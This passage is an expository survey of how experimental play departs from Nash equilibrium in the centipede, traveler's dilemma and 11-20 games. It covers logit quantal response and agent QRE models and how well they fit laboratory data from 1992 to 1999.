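# Departures from Nash play in the centipede, traveler's dilemma and 11-20 money request games, and how well quantal response models fit them

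## The three games, their Nash predictions and the logit rule

The centipede game, the traveler's dilemma and the 11-20 money request game are two-player games that economists use to test game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The theory's central prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Each game has short rules and an equilibrium that can be worked out by hand, but most people who play these games in experiments don't play the equilibrium. Quantal response models are one attempt to explain this difference, based on the assumptions that people make errors but choose better options more often than worse ones, and that each player's errors affect how good the other's options are.

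A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game. A pure strategy specifies one action wherever the player has to move, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several. The expected payoff of an option is its average payoff across everything the other player might do, weighted by probability. An option is a best response if no other option has a higher expected payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies.

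### The centipede game

The centipede game began as a side example in Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981), an article about how a monopolist might scare off rivals. Two players alternate moves, and at each move a player can either take, which ends the game, or pass, which increases the total payoff but gives the other player the next chance to take. Both know from the start how many moves there can be.

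The payoffs below, in cents, come from a four-move version of the centipede game that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran in the laboratory in 1992. Each pass doubles both amounts and swaps who gets the larger one. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018), a primer on quantal response, uses this version as its standard case.

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
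| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 takes at move 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Player 2 takes at move 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Player 1 takes at move 3 | 160 | 40 |
| Player 2 takes at move 4 | 80 | 320 |
| Nobody takes | 640 | 160 |

Backward induction solves a game of successive moves by working from the last move to the first. At move 4, player 2 takes, because taking pays 320 cents and passing pays 160. Player 1 can foresee this at move 3 and so takes there, because taking pays 160 and passing leads to 80. By the same reasoning, player 2 takes at move 2 to get 80 rather than 40, and player 1 takes at move 1 to get 40 rather than 20. The prediction is that player 1 takes at once, which gives player 1 40 cents and player 2 10 cents, although both would get four times as much if each passed once and player 1 then took at move 3.

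In every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game, not just the one found by backward induction, player 1 takes at move 1. Suppose instead that play sometimes gets past move 1, and look at the last move it ever reaches. If this is move 4, the player there takes because taking is better than passing. If it is an earlier move, the player there must take for certain, because otherwise play would sometimes reach a later move. Either way, the player who moved just before would have done better to take, so play would not have gotten that far. There are several Nash equilibria, but they differ only in what players plan for moves that are never reached. For example, player 2 can plan to pass at move 2 with a probability of up to one in seven, and to take at move 4, and player 1 will still have no reason to pass at move 1.

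Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, proved that the first player takes at once if it is common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at the points that play actually reaches. Common knowledge is a strong condition because everyone must know this, everyone must know that everyone knows it, and so on.

### The traveler's dilemma

In the traveler's dilemma, the players move at the same time, so the unravelling happens in their reasoning. Kaushik Basu devised the game in 1994 and later described it for general readers in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travelers. The manager does not know what the antiques cost, so he asks each traveler to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 without consulting the other. If the numbers agree, both travelers receive that amount. If they differ,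 the manager treats the lower number as the true price and pays it to both, adding $2 for the traveler who wrote it and deducting $2 from the other's payment. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, she gets $48 and he gets $44.

Suppose both travelers plan to claim $100. Lucy can do better by claiming $99, which pays her $101. Pete can see that too, and if he claims $99, her best reply is $98, which pays her $100. Her best reply to $98 is $97, and so on down to $2. Neither traveler can claim less than $2, and claiming more when the other claims $2 pays nothing, since the $2 penalty cancels the $2 price. The game's only Nash equilibrium is therefore (2, 2), which leaves each traveler $98 poorer than if both had claimed $100.

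The size of the reward and penalty, which game theorists call the bonus size (Δ here), does not affect this argument as long as it exceeds the $1 that a traveler gives up by going one step lower. Bonuses of $2 and $50 lead to the same equilibrium. Experimenters have often made use of this because the two games feel quite different to most people.

### The 11-20 money request game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game designed to study level-k reasoning, in which people think a limited number of steps ahead of a naive starting point. Each player asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. If one asks for 18 and the other for 19, the first gets 38 and the second 19. If they ask for 17 and 19, each gets only the amount requested.

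Players again have a reason to undercut each other, but here the best responses form a cycle. The best response to 20 is 19, to 19 it is 18, and so on down to 12, to which the best response is 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best response to it is 20, which starts the cycle again. A pure equilibrium would need two claims that are each a best response to the other, and this cycle of ten claims contains no such pair.

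The equilibrium therefore has to be mixed, and a player will mix only among claims that have the same expected payoff. Asking for 20 pays 20 for certain. Asking for 19 pays 19, plus 20 if the other player asks for 20. For the two to be equal, the other player must ask for 20 with probability 1/20, or 5%. A claim of 18 gives up two shekels, so the other player must ask for 19 with probability 2/20, or 10%. The same reasoning gives 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. These five probabilities add up to 75%, and the remaining 25% falls on 15. Players make no lower claims, because even 14 would pay an average of only 14 plus a quarter of 20, which is 19, less than the 20 they can get for certain.

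| Claim | Probability in equilibrium | Chance of the bonus | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5% | 0% | 20 |
| 19 | 10% | 5% | 20 |
| 18 | 15% | 10% | 20 |
| 17 | 20% | 15% | 20 |
| 16 | 25% | 20% | 20 |
| 15 | 25% | 25% | 20 |
| 14 | 0% | 25% | 19 |
| 11 to 13 | 0% | 0% | 11 to 13 |

Arad and Rubinstein give this as the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy (the unique symmetric equilibrium), assuming players care only about their average earnings in money. Strangely, among the requests it uses, those that sacrifice the most certain money are the most likely. Their probabilities have to be high enough to give the *other* player a reason to go one lower, and don't reflect how appealing the requests are to the player making them. Each player earns 20 shekels on average, which either could have guaranteed by asking for 20.

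### Where dominance applies

Equilibrium reasoning requires a player to predict what the other player will do, but ruling out a dominated strategy does not. One strategy dominates another if its payoff is never lower, whatever the other player does, and is sometimes higher. If both players repeatedly eliminate dominated strategies, a single prediction may remain.

In the centipede game, player 2's plan to pass at both moves is deleted first. Passing at move 2 and taking at move 4 pays the same if player 1 takes at move 1 or 3, and 320 instead of 160 if player 1 passes at both. Player 1's plan to pass at both moves is deleted next, because passing at move 1 and taking at move 3 is at least as good against each of player 2's remaining plans. Two more deletions, in the same order as backward induction, leave player 1 taking at move 1.

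In the traveler's dilemma, the deletion of dominated claims starts at the top. If the other traveler claims 100, a claim of 99 pays $101 and a claim of 100 pays $100. If the other claims 99, they pay $99 and $97. Against anything lower they pay the same, so 99 dominates 100. Once 100 is deleted, 98 dominates 99, and the process continues until 97 deletions after the first leave only the claim of 2. The first deletion requires no assumption about the other traveler, but the later ones depend on a long chain of assumptions about what each traveler believes the other has ruled out. If one traveler claims any number from 4 to 100, the other does better with some claim above 2 than with 2. A claim of 2 is better regardless of what the other traveler does only if the game is reduced to the claims 2 and 3, which gives it the structure of the prisoner's dilemma.

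In the 11-20 game no strategy is dominated, so iterated deletion removes nothing. Each claim from 11 to 19 is the unique best response to the claim one above it, and 20 is the unique best response to 11, so no other strategy can dominate any of them. Arad and Rubinstein designed the game without dominated strategies or a pure-strategy equilibrium because these might guide some players' choices in other ways. A model of noisy choice has to explain why people stop before the end of a chain of undercutting in the first two games, but which claims they choose from a cycle of best responses in the 11-20 game.

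### The logit rule and quantal response equilibrium

A player who best responds always chooses the option that pays more, whether the difference is one cent or a thousand dollars. But when psychologists asked people which of two lights was brighter, or which of two sounds was louder, people were mostly right when the difference was large and often wrong when it was small. Goeree and colleagues trace quantal response models to the theories of random choice that Louis Thurstone (1927) and Duncan Luce (1959) built around such findings. Quantal response models apply the same idea to differences in expected payoff.

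The version that most studies of these games use is the logit rule. If option k has expected payoff u(k), the rule makes the probability of choosing it proportional to exp(λ × u(k)), where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With two options this becomes

P(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (u(1) − u(2)))).

The number λ is the precision. At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and every option is equally likely. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches best response. At values in between, every option has some chance of being chosen, options with equal payoffs are equally likely, and errors that lose more are rarer. The probabilities depend only on payoff differences, so adding a fixed fee for taking part does not change them. Doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, which causes difficulties in games such as the centipede, where the stakes double at every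 pass.

The rule needs expected payoffs, and in a game those depend on how the other player behaves, which by assumption is also noisy. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, closed this loop. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) each player's choice probabilities are quantal responses to expected payoffs, and those payoffs are computed from the probabilities with which the other players really choose. Mathematically this is a fixed point: feed the probabilities into the response rule and the same probabilities come out. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such a point always exists, and that the logit version approaches Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. (They and later researchers also built an agent QRE, which applies the rule separately at each decision point of a game of successive moves, and others defined a regular QRE, which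 keeps only the requirement that better options are likelier and drops the particular formula.)

The cut-down traveler's dilemma with claims of 2 or 3 is small enough to solve. Let p be the probability that the other traveler writes 3. Writing 3 pays $3 if the other does the same and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3p. Writing 2 pays $4 against a 3 and $2 against a 2, for an expected payoff of 2 + 2p. The higher claim is worse by 2 − p dollars. In a QRE in which both travelers behave alike, p must therefore satisfy

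p = 1 / (1 + exp(λ × (2 − p))).

If λ = 1 and Lucy first believes that Pete is equally likely to write either number, her logit response is to write 3 with probability 0.18. Pete's logit response to that is to write 3 with probability 0.14. After another round or two, the probability settles at the fixed point, 0.134. The table gives the first response and the fixed point for three values of λ.

| Precision λ (per dollar) | Chance of writing 3 against a 50-50 opponent | Chance of writing 3 in the QRE |
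| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 32% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 13% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% |

Here the equilibrium correction is modest, and a QRE looks much like the Nash equilibrium with some noise added. In the full game, the two can differ much more. Suppose Pete picks his number uniformly at random from 2 to 100. If Lucy raises her claim from t to t + 1, she gains a dollar for each of the 99 − t numbers above her new claim, loses one dollar if Pete wrote t + 1, and loses two if he wrote t. The raise increases her expected payoff as long as 96 − t is positive. So her best answers to a completely random Pete are 96 and 97, at the opposite end of the range from the Nash equilibrium. A little of this effect remains when Pete is less random, and Lucy's high claims then give Pete a reason to claim more too. Because noise changes both players' incentives in this way, the whole distribution of claims can move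 far from 2.

Rosenthal had already worked through a similar case in the 1981 article, for a longer centipede game with smaller steps. Each player makes the better of two choices with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times the payoff difference, up to a maximum of 1. At the last move, taking is better by one unit, so player 2 takes with probability 0.9. One move earlier, player 1 can have 8 by taking or an average of 7.3 by passing, and takes with probability 0.78. One move before that, player 2 compares 9 with about 8.7, and the probability of taking falls to roughly 0.64. Passing becomes likelier at each earlier move, and becomes certain before the calculation gets back to the first move. The players still reason backward, but they treat later moves as uncertain, and a one-in-ten chance of error at the last move is enough to overturn the Nash prediction at the first.

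### What the noise stands for

The formula does not explain why people don't always choose the best option. The simplest reading is that they make mistakes in choosing. They slip, lose patience, or decide that a small gain does not justify the effort of working it out. Rosenthal gave reasons of this sort for doubting that later players would follow the equilibrium, and added that they might hold some other view of what is rational. For readers who thought such doubts far-fetched, he proposed a choice between taking a certain sum of money and letting a stranger, known to be very sensible, decide between two outcomes. Either both of you get nothing, or the stranger gets $1 and you get $1 million. He asked people what certain sum they would accept instead of leaving the decision to the stranger. They always named less than $1 million, although the stranger would gain a dollar by choosing the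 outcome they wanted.

In the other interpretation, a player picks the option that looks best but sees each expected payoff with a random disturbance added. A higher λ means smaller disturbances. Goeree and colleagues show that if the disturbances are independent draws from the same extreme-value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the chance that an option looks best is exactly the logit probability. Normally distributed disturbances give the similar probit rule. Economists often treat the disturbances as real differences in preferences that an outside observer cannot see, and the algebra is the same.

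The two readings predict identical choices in a single round, so one round of play cannot distinguish them, but they differ on what should happen when people play a game many times. Someone who slips may keep slipping, while someone with poor estimates should improve, since every round shows what the options pay. McKelvey and Palfrey made this point about estimates when they introduced QRE. On that view, λ rises with practice and play should end up close to Nash equilibrium. Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, accepts that experience sharpens estimates, but only while the other players' behavior stays stable, and in some games sharper responses make everyone's behavior start to shift.

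The basic theory does not fix the value of λ, so researchers estimate it from the choices people make, as McKelvey and Palfrey did in 1995 with a variety of experimental data sets. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the value of λ under which the model gives the observed choices the highest probability. Researchers also use that probability, usually reported as a logarithm, to compare models on the same data, with a penalty for additional adjustable parameters. In the centipede game, Nash equilibrium needs an added error term for this comparison, because it gives a pass at the first move zero probability, and a single such pass would make the probability of the whole data set zero.

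## Centipede experiments, 1992 to 1998: from altruistic opponents to noisy choice

### How people played in 1992

Rosenthal used a calculation and some informal questions to argue against backward induction, but he had no observations of people playing for money. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) reported such observations in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. They used the four-move game described above, a six-move game in which both amounts keep doubling for two more moves, and a high-stakes version of the four-move game with every payment four times as large.

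The players were 138 undergraduates from Caltech and Pasadena City College, who took part in seven sessions, according to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*. They kept the role of player 1 or player 2 for a whole session and never met the same opponent twice, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner or exploit what they had learned about one. They played anonymously over networked computers. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (Westveld and Hoff, 2010), which reanalyzes the four-move data, reports that the experimenters tried to make the rules common knowledge by reading the instructions aloud, running a practice session, and giving everyone a quiz, which they then corrected. The experimenters did not teach anyone what to do. Most people played ten games for cash. A player 1 who took at once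 every time would have earned $7, including $3 for showing up, while one participant left with $75 after less than an hour.

In an erratum to a later article, McKelvey and Palfrey (2015) list how many games reached each move and how often the player at that move chose to take.

| Move | Four-move games that got there | Share that ended there | Six-move games that got there | Share that ended there |
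| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 281 | 7% | 281 | 1% |
| 2 | 261 | 38% | 279 | 6% |
| 3 | 161 | 64% | 261 | 21% |
| 4 | 57 | 75% | 205 | 53% |
| 5 | | | 97 | 73% |
| 6 | | | 26 | 85% |

(The erratum has 52.7% for both move 4 and move 5 of the six-move game, but 71 of the 97 games that reached move 5 ended there, which is 73%.)

Nash equilibrium predicts 100% in the first row. The most common endings were moves 2 and 3 in the four-move game and moves 4 and 5 in the six-move game. Higher stakes made some difference, with 15% of the high-stakes games ending at the first move, according to the teaching site EconPort. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010) left the high-stakes version out of their analysis in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games* because it had produced so few games. Goeree and colleagues mention later experiments in which players could earn thousands of dollars. Players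 took more often in those, but still did not usually take at the first move.

The last row for each game is hard to explain with any theory based on what players expect of each other, because at the last move player 2 simply chooses between two amounts of money. In the four-move game, 14 of the 57 people in this position passed, which cost them $1.60 each. In the six-move game, 4 of 26 passed and gave up $6.40 each.

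Practice moved play only a little closer to the equilibrium. In the first round nobody took at move 1 in either game, and Kawagoe and Takizawa found that the most common ending was at move 3 in the shorter game and move 5 in the longer one. Westveld and Hoff fitted a straight line to the four-move results and found that play ended 0.067 of a move earlier for each additional game a person had played, or about 0.6 of a move earlier in the tenth game than in the first. To test whether this trend could be due to chance, they shuffled the order of the games 1,000 times while keeping the pairs and their results fixed. None of the shuffled data sets had as steep a slope.

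### Pretending to be an altruist

McKelvey and Palfrey first explained passing with a model of rational players who don't know whether their opponent is altruistic or selfish. A few players are altruists, who pass at every opportunity because passing increases the joint earnings, and the rest are selfish. Game theorists call this a game of incomplete information. A selfish player may then pass early on, as an altruist would, and take later.

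This can work with only a few altruists. Suppose 5% of the players in the four-move game are altruists and nobody makes mistakes. At move 4, a selfish player 2 takes. At move 3, player 1 can take 160 cents, or pass and end up with 640 if player 2 is an altruist and 80 if not. Passing is worthwhile only if the chance of facing an altruist is at least one in seven, and that chance depends on who passed at move 2. If every player 2 passed there, the chance would still be 5%, and player 1 would take. If only altruists passed there, player 1 would know player 2 was an altruist and pass in reply, so a selfish player 2 could earn 320 cents by passing too.

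In equilibrium, selfish player 2s pass at move 2 just often enough that one in seven of those who pass is an altruist. With 5% altruists, 35% of all player 2s pass and 65% take. Player 1 takes at move 3 with probability 6/7, which makes a selfish player 2 indifferent at move 2 between passing and taking 80 cents. At move 1, passing gives player 1 a 65% chance of 20 cents and a 35% chance of reaching a position worth 160, for an average of 69 cents. Taking gives 40 cents, so every player 1 passes. This holds as long as the share of altruists exceeds 1/49.

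The predicted take rates for the four moves are therefore 0%, 65%, 86% and 86%. The last four moves of the six-move game are the same game with larger amounts. Selfish players have no reason to take at any of the first three moves, so the predicted rates are 0% for each of those and then 65%, 86% and 86%. The students' rates in the six-move game were 1%, 6%, 21%, 53%, 73% and 85%. That is a good match for a theory with a single adjustable number, although the real rates rise more smoothly, and in the four-move game people took less often at moves 2 and 3 than predicted.

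Without errors, the theory also rules out taking at move 1, but this happened in 20 of the four-move games. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore added random errors, such as pressing the wrong key or forgetting whose turn it was. Kawagoe and Takizawa describe the final model as allowing for errors in players' beliefs as well as in their actions. Both kinds improved the fit significantly, and the estimated share of altruists was about 5%. Nine of the 138 participants behaved like altruists and always passed, while only one took at every opportunity. But the argument would work even if there were no altruists, as long as selfish players believed that there were a few and expected others to believe it too.

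### Passing when the total stays the same

To test this explanation, McKelvey, Palfrey and Mark Fey ran a second set of experiments, published in 1996. This time the two players' shares always totaled $3.20. If player 1 took at move 1, each player got $1.60. Every pass moved a quarter of the smaller share into the larger one, and the next player to move could take the larger share. If player 1 passed at move 1, player 2 could take $2.00 and leave $1.20. If player 2 also passed, player 1 could take $2.30 and leave 90 cents. By the last move of a six-move game, the shares were $2.82 and 38 cents.

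Passing in this game cannot raise the players' joint earnings, so people who care about joint earnings have no reason to pass. People who care about fairness should take at move 1, because only then is the money split equally. Backward induction also leads to taking at move 1, since each player would rather take the larger share than leave it to the other. And if altruists have no reason to pass, selfish players gain nothing by imitating them.

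Nevertheless, more than half of the games went past the first move, as Engineering & Science reported. Kawagoe and Takizawa report that in the first round, before anyone had experience, 28% of pairs in the six-move game finished at move 1 and another 55% at move 2. In a ten-move version, 37% finished at move 1 and 17% at move 2, so nearly half reached move 3. Something other than altruism must have made these people pass. But they stopped much sooner than the students of 1992, none of whom had taken at move 1 in the first round, so the experiment doesn't rule out altruism as an influence when the total was growing.

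Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey compared two explanations. In one, players mean to take at every move but sometimes fail to, at a rate that can change with experience, and they do not account for their opponents' failures. In the other, QRE, players allow for each other's errors. The researchers left altruists out of both because they expected very few in a game with no joint gains. According to Kawagoe and Takizawa, QRE fitted better in eight of the nine sessions.

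The sizes of the possible losses suggest why. A player who passes at move 1 to someone certain to take loses 40 cents, while passing at the last move of the six-move game loses $2.54. If errors depend on their cost, as they do in QRE, most of them should happen early, and in these experiments the take rate rose quickly after the first move. The "always take" player has no reason to err less when an error costs six times as much. Palfrey concluded that noise and differences in skill could explain both sets of experiments. "You don't have to hypothesize altruists or other extraneous factors," he told Engineering & Science.

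### Agent QRE, from the last move to the first

A quantal response model of a game with successive moves has to specify when players make errors. A player might make an error in choosing a complete plan at the start. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, developed the alternative, agent QRE, which treats each player as a team of agents, one for each decision point. Each agent makes a noisy choice based on the expected payoffs at that point and knows that all the other agents, including later ones on the same team, will also choose noisily.

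In the centipede game this is easy to calculate. The chance of taking at any move depends only on what happens later, so one can start at the last move, apply the logit rule, and work backward. The six-move game is a good example because the amounts become large. At move 6, player 2 can take $12.80, leaving $3.20 for player 1. If player 2 passes, player 1 gets $25.60 and player 2 gets $6.40. The calculation here uses McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate of the precision λ for this game, 0.61 per dollar.

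At move 6, taking is better by $6.40, so player 2 takes with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−0.61 × 6.40)) = 0.9802.

This leaves an error rate of about 2%. At move 5, player 1 can take $6.40. Passing gives player 1 $3.20 if player 2 then takes and $25.60 if player 2 makes the error, so it is worth

0.9802 × 3.20 + 0.0198 × 25.60 = 3.64.

Without the possible error, passing would be worth $3.20. Taking is still better by $2.76, but the difference is smaller than at move 6, and player 1 takes with probability 0.843.

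At move 4, by contrast, player 2 does better on average by passing, even though both players still know exactly which choices pay more at the moves that follow. Taking pays $3.20. If player 2 passes, there is an 84.3% chance that player 1 takes and leaves player 2 $1.60, and a 15.7% chance that player 1 passes and player 2 decides at move 6, a position worth $12.67 after allowing for player 2's own errors there. Passing therefore pays $3.34 on average, 14 cents more than taking.

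| Move | Player | Taking pays | Passing pays on average | Probability of taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 | $12.80 | $6.40 | 98% |
| 5 | 1 | $6.40 | $3.64 | 84% |
| 4 | 2 | $3.20 | $3.34 | 48% |
| 3 | 1 | $1.60 | $3.49 | 24% |
| 2 | 2 | $0.80 | $2.58 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | $0.40 | $2.32 | 24% |

At the first three moves, passing is better by almost $2, so taking is the error. Such small errors can have this effect because of the amounts at stake. Player 1 passes at move 5 only about one time in six, but passing gives player 2 about eight times as much as taking would.

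Increasing the precision λ doesn't always bring players closer to the Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0, player 1 takes at move 1 half the time. At λ = 0.61 the probability falls to 24%, because player 1 is now more likely to notice that passing is better. At λ = 3 it is 27%. Passing stops being better only when errors at the later moves have almost disappeared, and at λ = 10 the probability of taking is 85%.

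The same calculation works for the game with a constant total of $3.20. If λ is 1 per dollar, for instance, the chance of taking in the six-move version is 54% at move 1, 69% at move 2, 80% at move 3 and 93% at move 6. Passing is now the worse choice at every move, but the later errors reduce its average cost at move 1 to only 15 cents, so almost half of player 1s pass.

### Noise, altruists or both

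McKelvey and Palfrey fitted agent QRE to the 1992 data, first alone and then with some altruists added. In the combined model, altruists always pass, and everyone else follows the logit rule, knowing that altruists exist. The table shows the percentage of players who take at each move, using the erratum's corrected figures for the combined model.

| Game and move | Observed | Agent QRE | Agent QRE with altruists |
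| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-move, 1 | 7.1 | 24.6 | 8.5 |
| Four-move, 2 | 38.3 | 31.5 | 31.4 |
| Four-move, 3 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 77.9 |
| Four-move, 4 | 75.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Six-move, 1 | 0.7 | 23.6 | 2.9 |
| Six-move, 2 | 6.5 | 25.2 | 5.7 |
| Six-move, 3 | 21.5 | 24.0 | 8.8 |
| Six-move, 4 | 52.7 | 47.8 | 53.5 |
| Six-move, 5 | 73.2 | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Six-move, 6 | 84.6 | 98.0 | 93.1 |

The log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when a model fits better, is −424.9 for agent QRE in the four-move game and −534.0 in the six-move game, compared with −527.0 and −797.0 for random choice. McKelvey and Palfrey also tested a "noisy Nash" model, in which people play the equilibrium some of the time and choose at random otherwise. It fit best when the probability of equilibrium play was zero, which made it identical to random choice. With only one adjustable number, agent QRE correctly predicts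 that most people will pass early and take late, without assuming that anyone cares about the other player's earnings.

Adding altruists raises the scores to −402.5 and −454.4, a very large improvement for one extra parameter. The estimated share of altruists is only 4% in the four-move game and 3% in the six-move game. McKelvey and Palfrey could fairly write in 1998 that agent QRE accounts for behavior they had once attributed to altruism, but their own figures favor a model that combines agent QRE with altruists.

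Most of the improvement comes from the first two moves of the six-move game, where agent QRE alone predicts that about a quarter of players will take, but hardly any did. In that model, players pass early because they expect errors later, so precision must be low enough to make later errors reasonably common. That low precision also produces many errors at the first moves. Adding altruists gives players another reason to pass early, so the selfish players can be more precise. The estimated precision λ rises from 0.61 to 1.33 in the six-move game and from 1.70 to 3.31 in the four-move game.

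Both models predict too much taking at the last move. Matching the share of players who gave up money by passing there would require a λ of about 0.7 in the four-move game and 0.27 in the six-move game, less than half the values fitted to all the moves. The fitted values also differ between the games, at 1.70 for the four-move game and 0.61 for the six-move game, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap. Since λ measures sensitivity per dollar, and the final payments are four times as large in the six-move game, people may be responding more to proportions than to absolute amounts. Neither model captures a tendency to exit too early, which later researchers tried to explain. At move 3 of the four-move game, 64% of player 1s took $1.60, although passing would have earned them $2.18 on average, given how often player 2s passed at move 4.

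Westveld and Hoff also improved the fit to the four-move data by giving player 1s and player 2s different precisions and letting both grow with practice. The log-likelihood rose to −380.2. This was a better fit than the model with altruists, even after a penalty for the additional parameter. When they included practice but used one precision for both roles, the log-likelihood was only −417.8, so most of the improvement came from separating the roles. Average precision started at about 3.3 for player 1s and about 1.1 for player 2s, and both increased by about 3.5% with each game.

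In this version of the model, a more precise player 1 may take *less* often at the first move. If player 2 is very noisy, a player 1 who calculates well can expect to earn more by waiting for a mistake. McKelvey and Palfrey had made the same point using a chess expert who plays differently against a beginner than against another expert, and later experiments used real chess players to study how much the opponent matters. Students were assigned their roles at random, so it is hard to see why player 2s should be less precise. Their lower estimated precision may be partly because only they had the chance to pass at the last move.

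Westveld and Hoff then gave every participant a separate precision and learning rate. Because the experiment was anonymous, they now assumed that people knew only the average precision of players in the other role, rather than each opponent's precision. The model reproduced the differences among player 1s but not those among player 2s. They suspected the reason was that some player 2s kept passing at the last move, and proposed adding a group of altruists back into the model. They did not fit that version because there were only 29 player 2s, so a handful of them would have determined the result.

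### A hundred rounds, with exit points chosen in advance

An ordinary centipede game ends when one player takes, so nobody finds out how long the other would have waited. In *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, Nagel and Tang (1998) lengthened the game to twelve moves and asked both players to choose their exit points in advance. The players chose simultaneously, player 1 an odd number from 1 to 13 and player 2 an even number from 2 to 14. The game ended at the move given by the lower number, and choosing 13 or 14 meant never taking. The total payoff grew by about 40% with each move, and the player with the lower number got about 80% of it.

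Sixty students at the University of Bonn played in five groups of twelve, with six in each role. Each student played 100 rounds against randomly chosen opponents, compared with ten games in the 1992 experiment. After each round, the students saw only the lower of the two chosen numbers and the payments, which is what they would have learned in the ordinary game, but the experimenters saw both numbers.

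| Player 1's choice | Share | Player 2's choice | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 4 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 6 | 11.3% |
| 7 | 26.1% | 8 | 33.1% |
| 9 | 33.1% | 10 | 31.1% |
| 11 | 22.5% | 12 | 14.3% |
| 13 | 10.8% | 14 | 7.7% |

Most players planned to take somewhere in the middle of the game. Player 2s chose the dominated strategy of never taking 7.7% of the time, but two players in the same group accounted for most of those choices.

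Play did not converge to the equilibrium. One group drifted slightly toward earlier exits, and the others showed no clear movement. This is hard to reconcile with projections from shorter experiments. The economist Klaus Zauner had predicted convergence after about 80 rounds, and Westveld and Hoff later extended their own estimates to 100 games and projected that nearly every game would end at the first move. Nagel and Tang also fitted the precision λ separately to successive blocks of ten rounds and found no increase, although McKelvey and Palfrey had expected it to rise with experience. Nagel and Tang acknowledged that people who repeatedly meet the same six opponents might keep some cooperation going. But they saw no significant trend in the individual sessions of 1992 either, where nobody met the same opponent twice, and suspected that the apparent trend came from pooling the sessions.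 Westveld and Hoff's shuffling test, which reordered the games within each session, makes chance an unlikely explanation for that trend in the four-move data, but it cannot show whether the trend would have continued.

Nagel and Tang next compared QRE with several models of learning. They used ordinary QRE rather than agent QRE because players now chose complete plans. They scored each model by the squared distance between the probabilities it assigned to a player's possible choices in a round and the choice the player made. A score of 0 means every forecast was perfect, and 2 means the model assigned probability 1 to a wrong choice every time.

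| Model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.99 |
| Fictitious play | 1.32 |
| Random choice | 0.86 |
| QRE | 0.79 |
| Three reinforcement models | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| Each person's own average over all rounds | 0.54 |

In fictitious play, people choose the best response to their opponents' past choices. Nobody would choose 14 after the first few rounds, so 13 would soon stop being a best response, and choices would gradually move toward the equilibrium. In a reinforcement model, people know nothing about the structure of the game. They keep a running total of what each number has earned them, with older rounds counting for less, and are more likely to choose numbers with higher totals.

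QRE was only slightly better than random choice, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The reinforcement models were much better, but they had the advantage of making a separate forecast for each person and updating it after every round, while QRE gave the same forecast for everyone in a role. The shares in the table of choices imply that no fixed forecast of that kind could have scored below about 0.755, so QRE got roughly two-thirds of the way from random choice to the best score it could have achieved. The best model used each person's average, calculated after the fact, and involved no learning. Much of the reinforcement models' gain over QRE therefore probably came from tracking individual habits.

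Players did learn, though, and Nagel and Tang could describe this learning more directly. A player who has chosen the lower number knows that going even lower would have paid less and that going higher might have paid more. A player who has chosen the higher number knows that it would have been better to go just below the opponent. Players tended to adjust in the direction that would have helped. For example, after choosing 9 and taking first, player 1s moved to a higher number in the next round 29% of the time and to a lower one 9% of the time. After choosing 9 and finding that player 2 had taken first, they moved higher 13% of the time and lower 38% of the time. These adjustments largely offset each other, which helps to explain why people kept responding to experience for 100 rounds without getting much closer to the equilibrium.

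Nagel and Tang thought this pattern also counted against the 1992 altruist model. If players were responding to a stable belief about how many altruists there were, one round's result should not have changed their next choice so sharply. McKelvey and Palfrey had noticed two people in their own experiment who changed their exit points in this way and had attributed this to randomness. QRE has the same difficulty, because with a fixed precision it gives player 1 the same probabilities in the next round whether or not player 2 took first in the last one.

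## The traveler's dilemma since 1999: why the size of the penalty matters

### Six bonus sizes with one Nash prediction

The traveler's dilemma tests noisy choice more cleanly than the centipede game because researchers can change the bonus size Δ without changing the Nash equilibrium. In *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999) compared bonuses of 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 and 80 cents. Claims could range from 80 to 200 cents, so the Nash prediction was always 80. Each session had about 10 to 12 players, who met a randomly chosen opponent in each of ten rounds.

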